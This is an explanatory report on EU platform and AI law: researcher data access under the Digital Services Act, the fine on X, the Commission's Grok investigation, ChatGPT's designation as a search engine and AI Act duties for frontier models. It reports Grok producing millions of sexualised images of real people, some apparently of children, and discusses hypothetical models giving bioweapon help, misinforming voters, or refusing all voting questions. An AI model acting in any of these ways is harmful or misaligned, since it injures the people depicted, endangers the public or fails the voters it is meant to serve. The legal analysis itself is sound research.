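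Researchers have promised to publish their results free of charge, but publication may be difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that other academics cannot check a study properly if its authors are not allowed to share the data. They suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

### A slow start

Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses in the spring before the portal opened, and 89 per cent of respondents expected to apply for non-public data. They were most interested in TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. The largest group, 42 per cent, chose effects on elections, public debate and public security as their main focus. Over half wanted data on how the platforms' systems work or how the companies govern them.

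The respondents planned 448 applications in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it. Regulators must publish any later approvals on the portal.

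The survey was always likely to overstate demand, because it circulated among researchers who already cared about the subject. But respondents had also predicted what would hold them back:

- funding (58 per cent);
- the application process (47 per cent);
- meeting the compliance requirements (45 per cent);
- legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying the platforms (43 per cent).

Only 39 per cent had access to the kind of secure computer system that a regulator may require for sensitive data.

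Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for their failure. They prepared their application as if for a research grant, but they were asking an authority for a legal decision that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also accept that access to such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. That is a fair defence of careful vetting, but the need for so much support means that the right mainly helps researchers backed by a large institution.

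At the May roundtable, platforms and search engines told the Commission and regulators about their preparations and promised to cooperate. The Commission said it remained responsible for enforcing the companies' duty to hand over data. However, that duty begins only when a company receives a reasoned request, and most of the early delay came before then.

### X and public data

The duty to share public data, in Article 40(12), is older, and the Commission has enforced it against X. Twitter ran a programme that gave academics access to posts until Elon Musk's company closed it in the spring of 2023. Article 40(12) began to apply to X that August, and the Commission ruled on 5 December 2025 that X had been in breach ever since. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 as evidence of censorship, and the Commission released its own version in May,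 according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

For the first few months, researchers could either pay up to $5,000 a month for X's commercial interface or write to an email address that X had not publicised. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that X approved no application before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began. The acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7 per cent, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

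X had three employees working part-time on researchers' applications for data access. It sometimes left researchers without an answer for more than a month, but expected them to answer its questions within two weeks. It also rejected applicants for reasons that do not appear in Article 40(12), such as being based outside the EU.

X's reading of "systemic risk" excluded even more research. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American researcher who collects posts from several countries to study foreign interference in elections, including European ones. X would have objected that the project studied how people misused X rather than how X worked, and that it was not exclusively about the EU. The Commission rejected both arguments. Researchers may study content and user behaviour, and collect data from other countries if it helps them understand risks in Europe.

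Successful applicants could collect one million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. X's terms also banned scraping, the use of software to copy data from web pages. The Commission held that a company may not use its contracts to stop qualified researchers from collecting public data independently. Such researchers do not need the company's permission, although Marsh and Seiling warn that X may still block them until they prove they qualify.

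X argued that the Act's wording was vague and that the European Commission had given no guidance. The Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that X had almost two decades of experience giving researchers public data. X also cited its audit report as evidence that the rules allowed different interpretations. The Commission answered that it need not accept an audit at face value, particularly where the auditor has reached no conclusion on duties already under investigation. On this view, a company has little protection against a fine when its auditor withholds an opinion, though it may avoid an unwelcome recommendation.

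### How the Commission set the fine

The €120 million consists of three separate fines, and researcher access accounts for a third of the total.

| Breach | Fine | Commission's view of its nature |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading "verified" badges, Art. 25(1) | €45 million | Particularly serious |
| Inadequate public archive of adverts, Art. 39 | €35 million | Serious |
| Obstructing researchers' access to public data, Art. 40(12) | €40 million | Serious |

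The Commission had to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of each breach. All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months and affected a service with about twice as many EU users as the threshold for a very large platform. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and reduced the fines because this was its first such decision under a new law. It did not publish a formula linking these factors to the fines.

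The Commission treated Musk's companies as a single economic unit, so for each breach it applied the Act's 6 per cent limit to the turnover of everything he ultimately controls. It also made Musk personally liable, along with three of the companies. X supplied turnover only for X Holdings, and that figure is redacted in the published text. The fine's financial impact is therefore hard to judge, though the Commission called it a relatively small proportion of turnover.

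The Commission held that X's obstruction of researchers was more serious because it made it harder to supervise X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission therefore treated outside research as part of how platforms are supervised. A company that shuts researchers out can expect a fine even if nobody has shown what they would have found.

### The remedy and the court case

The decision also ordered X to end the breaches or face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Under the plan that the European Commission accepted in July 2026, X must screen researchers faster, stop charging eligible researchers, and change its terms so they no longer forbid these researchers to scrape public data.

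Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, doubt that this will be enough. They tested Instagram's and TikTok's research tools, which were more mature than X's. They recorded what the two services showed to accounts they controlled during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts with the research tools.

Instagram's tool leaves out accounts with too few followers, and this rule alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts that users had seen. Between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and political posts disappeared at about twice that rate. For the remaining posts, TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. The missing information included moderation labels and labels for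 AI-generated content.

A platform could approve every applicant and still withhold the most important evidence. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data", but the phrase is undefined, and neither the Act nor the plan defines "publicly accessible". Bekavac and Palmieri suggest that X's auditor should compare the data researchers receive with what users see. This would be a much better test than checking that X has an application form, and their own study shows that the comparison is feasible.

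X has asked the EU courts to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government announced that it would join the case on Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The EU said it would continue to pursue the fine, according to France 24's *The EU vows to pursue a €120 million fine on X* (2026). The decision still required X to make a provisional payment or provide a financial guarantee while the challenge was pending. If X wins outright, the order that led to its action plan would also be annulled, but Article 40(12) would still apply to X and every other designated service.

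### Researchers who sue

Researchers who are refused data can complain to the Commission or to a national regulator, but the Commission looks for signs of a systematic breach and does not rule on individual refusals. Its case against X took two years. A German court has since offered researchers a faster remedy.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation, asked X for access to its public data to study attempts to manipulate Hungary's 2026 elections. X refused, and the organisation sued in Berlin. On 17 February 2026, the city's higher regional court ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no limit on quantity. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the winning side's account of the ruling.

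The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It also let them sue in Germany, although X has its EU base in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. X had argued that only individuals could be researchers and that this applicant was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court rejected both objections, which should help other campaign groups.

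Other German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and claimants who want an urgent order must act quickly. The same organisation lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long. A lawsuit also draws attention to the researchers. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the US House committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the Act.

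### After the results come out

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation requires a company to reply to a study, investigate its findings or fix anything. Each company must run a contact point for researchers, but only to help them obtain data. Article 40 therefore imposes none of the five levels of duty once results are published. A company can ignore a fault that a vetted researcher found using the company's own data, although it would have to answer a paid auditor's recommendation about the same fault within a month.

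The usual objection to a duty to answer, that companies would be overwhelmed by weak reports, is much less convincing for vetted research than for reports that anyone can submit. It is a reasonable worry for open submissions, as the panel that judged the OLMo reports found. But a regulator screens each application for vetted research, and there were only 49 in nearly seven months. A short written reply to each published study would take a very large platform little effort.

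Without such a duty, results can still reach someone with power over the company, most directly if researchers send them to the Commission. The delegated regulation describes researchers' findings as "valuable input" for enforcement. For example, a study by the Institut des Systèmes Complexes, a French research institute, found that X's public archive contained only 58 per cent of the adverts shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024. According to Fabbri, the Commission confirmed the problem with its own research and cited the study in its decision that the archive broke the law.

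X now has to improve the archive, so an outside finding contributed to a duty to correct. But the duty came from the Commission's decision, not the study, and the Commission also had evidence from its own tests. The process was also slow. X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan, more than two years after the last of the adverts in the study appeared.

Results can also influence the company's next yearly risk assessment. Vetted research is unusually hard to leave out because the company has known the topic since it received the regulator's request, and it cannot easily claim that the sample was unrepresentative if it supplied the data. The company's auditor could use the study in a recommendation, which the company would have to answer.

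### What Article 40 adds to the sample findings

Sample A concerned Americans, so suppose again that researchers wanted to test Google's AI Overviews before a European election. Internal data could show how many people received a wrong polling date, which outsiders cannot learn by querying the product. It would also address Anthropic's objection to the American study, that the testers had not used the product as ordinary users do. But the regulator's decision alone can take 80 working days, or about four months. Researchers might get public data faster, though it is unclear whether an answer generated for one person counts as publicly accessible. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which brings it within Article 40 too.

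In sample B, the academic who tested the hiring tool cannot use Article 40, because the developer does not run a designated service. A vetted researcher studying LinkedIn, which is designated, could learn more than the original test showed. Data on what the system recommended to whom might reveal whether it was penalising career breaks or reflecting a real difference in qualifications. Even if this gave LinkedIn a likely explanation for the disparity, Article 40 would not require the company to remove the disparity.

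Sample C gains almost nothing from Article 40. The article does not cover a frontier developer's internal test results unless the developer also runs a designated service and the data concern that service. The testers also already have their evidence, so more data would not help them much.

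## Chatbots under the Digital Services Act: Grok and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act covers online services, so it affects an AI developer only if a designated service uses the developer's model or the developer runs such a service itself. Both have now happened. X already had to follow the Act's strictest rules when it added Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, a company in the same group, to its platform. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to its list of very large search engines.

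### How outsiders measured the Grok images

Since 2024, X users have been able to use Grok to write text, make images and add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Anyone who mentions @Grok under a post gets a public reply. The Independent reports that more and more users asked Grok to undress people in photographs during December 2025, and that X added a feature for altering real photos on 29 December.

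AI Forensics, a European non-governmental organisation, published the first large-scale analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by subject, and sorted them with a Google AI model. People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people looked like women. In 2 per cent of the images, someone looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

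The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and classified them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 per cent of the sample, according to the results table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok made about three million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the average as 190 a minute.

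CCDH did not analyse the prompts, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and pictures of invented ones. In its own, more conservative count, The New York Times (2026) still estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain. It is 0.5 per cent of the total, which implies only about 100 images in the sample, and the ages are guesses from appearance. Bouchaud's 30 images would scale up to about 7,000, although that sample covered different dates and was not random. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH gave the figure as an estimate rather than a minimum, and its label was "likely children" rather than a legal category.

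### What made X change the tool

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) includes a timeline of the events up to mid-January. The table adds the later publications and the Commission's investigation.

| January 2026 | Outside evidence | Authorities | X and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Users' complaints | French authorities open an investigation after two lawmakers raise the matter | Elon Musk threatens consequences for users who make illegal content |
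| 5–7 | AI Forensics' first analysis, then a report with *Wired* on Grok's own website | | |
| 8–9 | | The Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents until the end of 2026 | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12–15 | | The UK and California open investigations; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | X adds technical limits on undressing people |
| 22 | CCDH and *The New York Times* publish their estimates | | |
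| 26 | | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

CCDH's estimate cannot have caused either restriction, because X had introduced both before the estimate was published. It may have strengthened the case for a formal investigation, but the Commission had ordered X to preserve evidence two weeks before the estimate came out. AI Forensics published before X acted, so its work could have contributed. The French investigation, the Commission's order and heavy press coverage came in the same week, and there is no public evidence of how much each mattered. The timeline includes no court order before either change.

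Official pressure was probably the main reason X restricted the tool. Musk's first public response put the responsibility on users, and X imposed the restriction the day after the Commission's order. This is only a guess from the dates, since X had no duty to tell anyone why it made the change. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a post from the Grok account mentioned "lapses in safeguards", but that account publishes a chatbot's output, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI had concluded.

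Outsiders also had to check X's fix. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The paywall alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because it limits who can make images, not what the images show. AI Forensics infers that X had added some safeguards.

On 20 January, after the repair, Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals, and *Wired* had found far more explicit material on Grok's own website than on X. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, found that people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. AI Forensics notes that the Digital Services Act does not currently cover Grok's website and app. xAI could therefore leave a capability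 on the website and app after X had restricted it on the platform.

### Whether Grok belonged in X's risk reports

X had published three annual risk reports, and none named Grok. Vergnolle argues that this was a failure to apply the law. Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess risks from its service and from "related systems". Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X therefore had to assess it.

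Vergnolle also criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X had controls in place.

X could reply that it assessed the risk without naming Grok. AI Forensics notes that X describes generative AI in its reports as a significant source of risk, including for illegal content. According to the reports, X's rules apply equally to AI-generated and other content, and its safeguards include labels for manipulated media and software that recognises known abuse images.

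That reply overlooks newly generated images. The recognition software compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of images already on file, so it can't match a picture that Grok has just made. An assessment of Grok itself would have had to cover whether the tool refused such requests, and Bouchaud found that it complied with very plain ones.

X could add that it launched the photo-editing feature after finishing its 2025 report. That fairly answers a complaint about the annual report, but the Act also requires an assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. X's best argument concerns the Grok website, which is a separate product. That argument does not apply to @Grok, which published its images on X.

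### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of Grok on its platform, and whether it submitted a separate risk report before launching Grok's features. The announcement says that the risks "seem to have materialised" and does not credit any outside group.

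On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided. The Act sets no deadline for a decision. The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu after opening proceedings, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in August 2027. Meanwhile, the EU has used a separate law, the AI Act, to ban AI tools that undress people in images. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are better than vigorously enforcing existing rules. The Grok case supports that doubt, because the duty to assess risks before launch was already in force.

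### Notices about a single item

Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives anyone the right to notify a hosting service of specific content they consider illegal, so a person whose photo Grok had altered could send a notice without waiting for the Commission. Hosting services store information that their users provide, and the article binds small ones as well as very large ones.

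The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact web address. It should also contain the sender's name and email address, except for certain child abuse offences, and a statement of good faith. The service must then:

- confirm that it has received the notice;
- decide on it in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner";
- tell the sender without undue delay what it has decided and how to challenge the decision.

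The service owes the person who found the problem a duty to receive, assess and answer their notice. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the decision and does not require removal after every notice. But once a clear notice has made the service aware of illegal content, it has a strong reason to remove it, because it can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves the content online.

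A national regulator can name an independent body with proven expertise as a "trusted flagger", and online platforms must give its notices priority. AI Forensics sent its evidence, including images of people who might be minors, to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger for child abuse material.

Neither kind of notice is much use against a pattern of model behaviour, because a notice concerns one item at one address and the service has met its duty once it decides on that item. X could have removed every reported image and left the tool as it was. At CCDH's rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, people could not have written notices fast enough. A statistical study like Bouchaud's is far better evidence of what is wrong with the tool, but Article 16 does not require X to answer it.

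A platform can also answer a report with a short refusal. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported a post promoting tools that undress people in photos. X replied that the post did not violate its policies. Under Article 16, the question would be whether the post was illegal, which X's policies do not determine, but Marsh does not say which reporting form the group used.

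### Appeals and complaints

A user who disagrees with a decision has further options, but most apply only to online platforms, which are services that spread users' content to the public. X is plainly an online platform, but ChatGPT's position is less clear because the Commission has designated it as a search engine.

| Route | What the user gets | X | ChatGPT's search function |
|---|---|---|---|
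| Notice of illegal content, Art. 16 | A decision, and information on how to challenge it | Yes | Only if a search engine is a hosting service |
| Complaint to the company, Art. 20 | A free review, not by software alone | Yes | Only if ChatGPT is also an online platform |
| Certified dispute body, Art. 21 | An outside opinion that does not bind the company | Yes | Only if ChatGPT is also an online platform |
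| Complaint to the national regulator, Art. 53 | An assessment by the regulator | Yes | Yes |

The Act names three types of intermediary service but does not say which of them includes search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that a search engine is a hosting service because it stores users' queries to personalise results, though they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus. Even if they are right, Article 16's notice procedure does not fit ChatGPT well. The answer comes from the model rather than from the user who provided the query, and a private answer has no public address to put in a notice.

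Lorente and Gardhouse also see platform features in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can offer to others. A notice about an illegal custom GPT would make much more sense, since a user created it and other people can find it. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains how to report content, including illegal content, from within the company's products. OpenAI reviews these reports and may remove or restrict the reported content.

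Of the four routes, only a complaint to a regulator suits a finding about a pattern of behaviour. Under Article 53, users or organisations acting for them can allege any breach of the Act, including a poor risk assessment. The regulator must assess the complaint, but only the Commission can enforce the risk duties of very large services, so the regulator would have to refer complaints about those duties to the Commission. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator acted on 1.3 per cent of complaints in its first year. It is unclear from this figure how many of the complaints had merit, but a researcher should not count on quick results.

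### Why ChatGPT is legally a search engine

Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT with web access takes a question, searches the web and writes an answer with links. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that the format does not matter under this definition, and neither does the fact that some websites block ChatGPT, because Google does not index every page either. They also cite a recital of the AI Act that describes a chatbot that searches the web as a possible search engine.

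The Commission took much the same view. According to PPC Land, it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) notes that this was the first such designation of an AI assistant. When Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation in February, no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. But a challenge from OpenAI would look awkward because, as *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports, the company's own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act since 2024.

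OpenAI also supplied the figure that led to the designation, 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. That figure includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function. When OpenAI declared 120.4 million users in October 2025, it stressed that this was "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025).

### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

ChatGPT often answers from what its model learned in training, without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it uses search for 46 per cent of queries. The dispute is over whether OpenAI's new duties also cover answers given without a search.

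Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that even if it covers only search, the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess under Article 34. Vergnolle relies on the same term for Grok, so the Commission's decision on X could settle much of the question for OpenAI.

The first argument for a narrower reading is that the Act's user count covers people who see information that a search engine has indexed, and OpenAI counted only those people. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service, but this comparison shows that one app can contain both covered and uncovered parts.

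A strict split would be hard to apply to ChatGPT, though. The software determines whether to search, so two people could ask the same question and only one would get an answer covered by the Act. That step is also part of the search function, so if ChatGPT fails to search when it should, the risk comes from the design of the search service. OpenAI should have to assess that risk even on the narrow reading.

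The scope matters a great deal for sample C, the model that gives help towards making a biological weapon, but not for sample B. Public security is one of the risks that OpenAI must assess, but the dangerous help might come from the model's training rather than from search. If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI must consider the danger in its risk assessment, and the testers can send their evidence to the Commission without publishing it. If it is not, the Act does little to help the testers.

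### What OpenAI must do, and when

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification to meet the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027", so OpenAI still had a few weeks in early December 2026. News reports give different dates. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the end of November, only three months after the designation, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

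From then on it must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of the adverts it began showing European users in August 2026. It will also have to assess major new features before launch, which is the duty at issue in the Grok investigation. The Commission supervises OpenAI together with the Irish regulator.

### Sample finding A under ChatGPT's new duties

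In the American study, one in ten of ChatGPT's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated. Suppose the same researchers repeat the test in French in February 2027, two months before France's presidential election, and get the same result. They then send OpenAI their questions, the answers and the correct information.

OpenAI must give the researchers somewhere to send their findings. EdLaw's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* sets out the rules on contact points, including one for users. Under Article 12, users must be able to reach the company directly, not only through automated tools. But this does not oblige OpenAI to investigate what it receives or answer the researchers.

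Article 16 would not help them either, because a wrong registration deadline is not usually illegal content. Even if a court found one answer illegal, its ruling would not correct the chatbot's later answers.

The duty to assess is more promising, although OpenAI's first risk assessment is due by January 2027, before the French results exist, and the next is not due until a year later. The American study came out in time for the first assessment. OpenAI could correctly object that the study tested American election rules, but it is still plainly relevant to the risk that ChatGPT misinforms European voters, because it tested the same product on the same kind of question.

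Recent cases suggest that leaving such a study out would be risky. Writing for CCDH, Sarah K (2026) reports in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission has provisionally found Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. Sarah K adds that the Commission faulted Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. By the same logic, OpenAI would need to know how often ChatGPT gets voting questions wrong in Europe, rather than simply observe that all chatbots make mistakes.

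A second provisional finding against Meta, over scam adverts, goes further. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says that Meta should take account of the best available evidence on scammers' tactics. It also criticises Meta's tools for reporting scams and suggests letting users report them in high volumes. If the Commission took the same approach to election errors, it could expect OpenAI to accept a file of many wrong answers at once. That would come close to a channel for reporting patterns of errors, which Article 16 lacks. But Meta can still contest both findings, and the Commission would first have to decide that election errors called for the same measure.

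OpenAI must also reduce the risk, and this duty continues between annual assessments. It could make ChatGPT search the web for every question about voting, show the official election website, or decline to answer and link to that site. OpenAI may choose its measures, provided they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An error rate of one in ten, two months before an election, would be good evidence that the existing measures were not effective. A lower rate would not by itself show that they were, because a chatbot could avoid errors by refusing every question about voting, which would not help voters.

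Nobody can enforce this quickly. The researchers could complain to the French regulator or write directly to the Commission, which is not obliged to open an investigation. According to Verfassungsblog, investigations usually take 18 to 24 months, so one opened in March 2027 would probably end between September 2028 and March 2029. The audit would be little faster. If OpenAI follows X's timetable, its first audit will cover 2027, and it will have to respond to any recommendation on voting answers in early 2028. To get a response in time for the election, the researchers would depend on publicity and OpenAI's willingness to act.

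The designation also depends on the number of users, not the number of errors. Claude did worst in the American study, but the Commission has not designated it, so Anthropic would have none of these new duties even if Claude did as badly in France.

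## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers depend mainly on how capable a model is, not on how many people use it, so they apply to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI and Google. They also apply before a model has harmed anyone. This makes the Act the most promising EU law for sample C, in which testers show that a model gives serious help towards a biological weapon. Enforcement is its weak point, because the testers have no right to an answer from the developer and the authorities are not required to use their powers.

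### Which models carry the heavier duties

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Under Articles 53 and 54, its developer must keep technical documentation, give those companies the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

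Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". In the AI Act, this means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is narrower than the society-wide harms listed in the Digital Services Act. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because many businesses use it.

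Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the system relies on developers to report their own models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

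The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 contains four duties. An outsider's finding affects each of them differently.

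| Duty on the developer | Effect of an outsider's finding |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | The duty already applies, but the finding may show that the developer's tests were inadequate |
| Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks | The duty already applies, but the finding may show that the assessment is wrong or the safeguards do not work |
| Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The finding can trigger a report if it shows that serious harm has occurred |
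| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | The duty already applies, but the finding may reveal a weakness |

Suppose a doctor discovers that a patient died after following a chatbot's advice, and sends the conversation to the developer. The developer now knows about a serious incident, which the Act defines as specified grave harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must report the incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must describe possible corrective measures, but this requirement does not oblige the developer to carry them out.

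In sample C, no incident has occurred, so the developer has nothing to report under this duty, however dangerous the model is.

The duty to assess and mitigate covers sample C because it extends to risks that have not yet materialised. It also amounts to a duty to correct, although the developer can choose the method. But Article 55 does not require the developer to keep a channel open for external findings, reply to them or deal with them by any deadline. If the developer ignored strong evidence, the Commission could argue that the developer's assessment was inadequate, but the Commission would first have to hear about the evidence and decide to pursue it.

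### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the practical detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter as independent experts. Two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

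The Code is voluntary. A developer can sign it and use it to show compliance with the Act, or can show compliance in another way. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code has not automatically broken the Act.

The promises still carry some legal weight. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether signatories keep them, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account when it sets a fine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Commission could therefore find it a useful standard for judging other developers too.

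By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 still binds developers that have not signed if their models are advanced enough, but outsiders cannot hold them to the specific steps in the Code.

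### Looking for incidents and reporting them

Under Measure 9.1 of the Code, signatories promise to check news stories, police reports, social media, academic papers, public databases of AI incidents and other outside sources for signs of serious incidents. A signatory would therefore struggle to excuse itself by saying that nobody had sent it a widely reported study.

The commitment to receive reports is weaker. Signatories must make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". The Code also requires signatories to consider methods of monitoring a model after release, such as anonymous channels, incident forms and bug bounties, but they do not have to adopt any particular one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the reporting commitment as a requirement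 to let third parties report "through clear channels", which is firmer than the Code's wording.

Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has 2 to 15 days to send the AI Office a first report.

| Harm to which the model led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
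| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must report even if the model's involvement was indirect or is unproven, as long as it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. An outsider's evidence can therefore start the reporting period. If the doctor in the earlier example wrote to the developer on 1 March and the link looked plausible, the developer should report to the AI Office by 11 March.

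The first report must include what the developer has done or intends to do, "if anything", which suggests that a developer could report a death and propose no change. Under the Code, however, an incident is resolved only once the developer has adopted corrective measures. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until then, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These requirements make it harder to leave a fault uncorrected, but the reports go to the authorities, and the doctor need not receive one.

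### Outside evaluators and protection from retaliation

The Code gives one group of outsiders a much better position. After a model goes on sale, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to it. These are people or organisations that do not depend on the developer financially or take instructions from it. Access covers:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
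- the model's chains of thought, where they exist, which are the text it produces while working through a problem;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

A tester in sample C would find the version without safeguards especially useful because its answers show how much information about biological weapons the model can provide, while the public version's answers also depend on how well its filters work. A developer does not have to give this access if the model is no riskier than another that has already passed an assessment.

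Developers choose the evaluators. They must publish suitable selection criteria, but the Code does not specify how many evaluators are enough or let rejected applicants appeal. The AI Office is trying to settle at least some of the criteria. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

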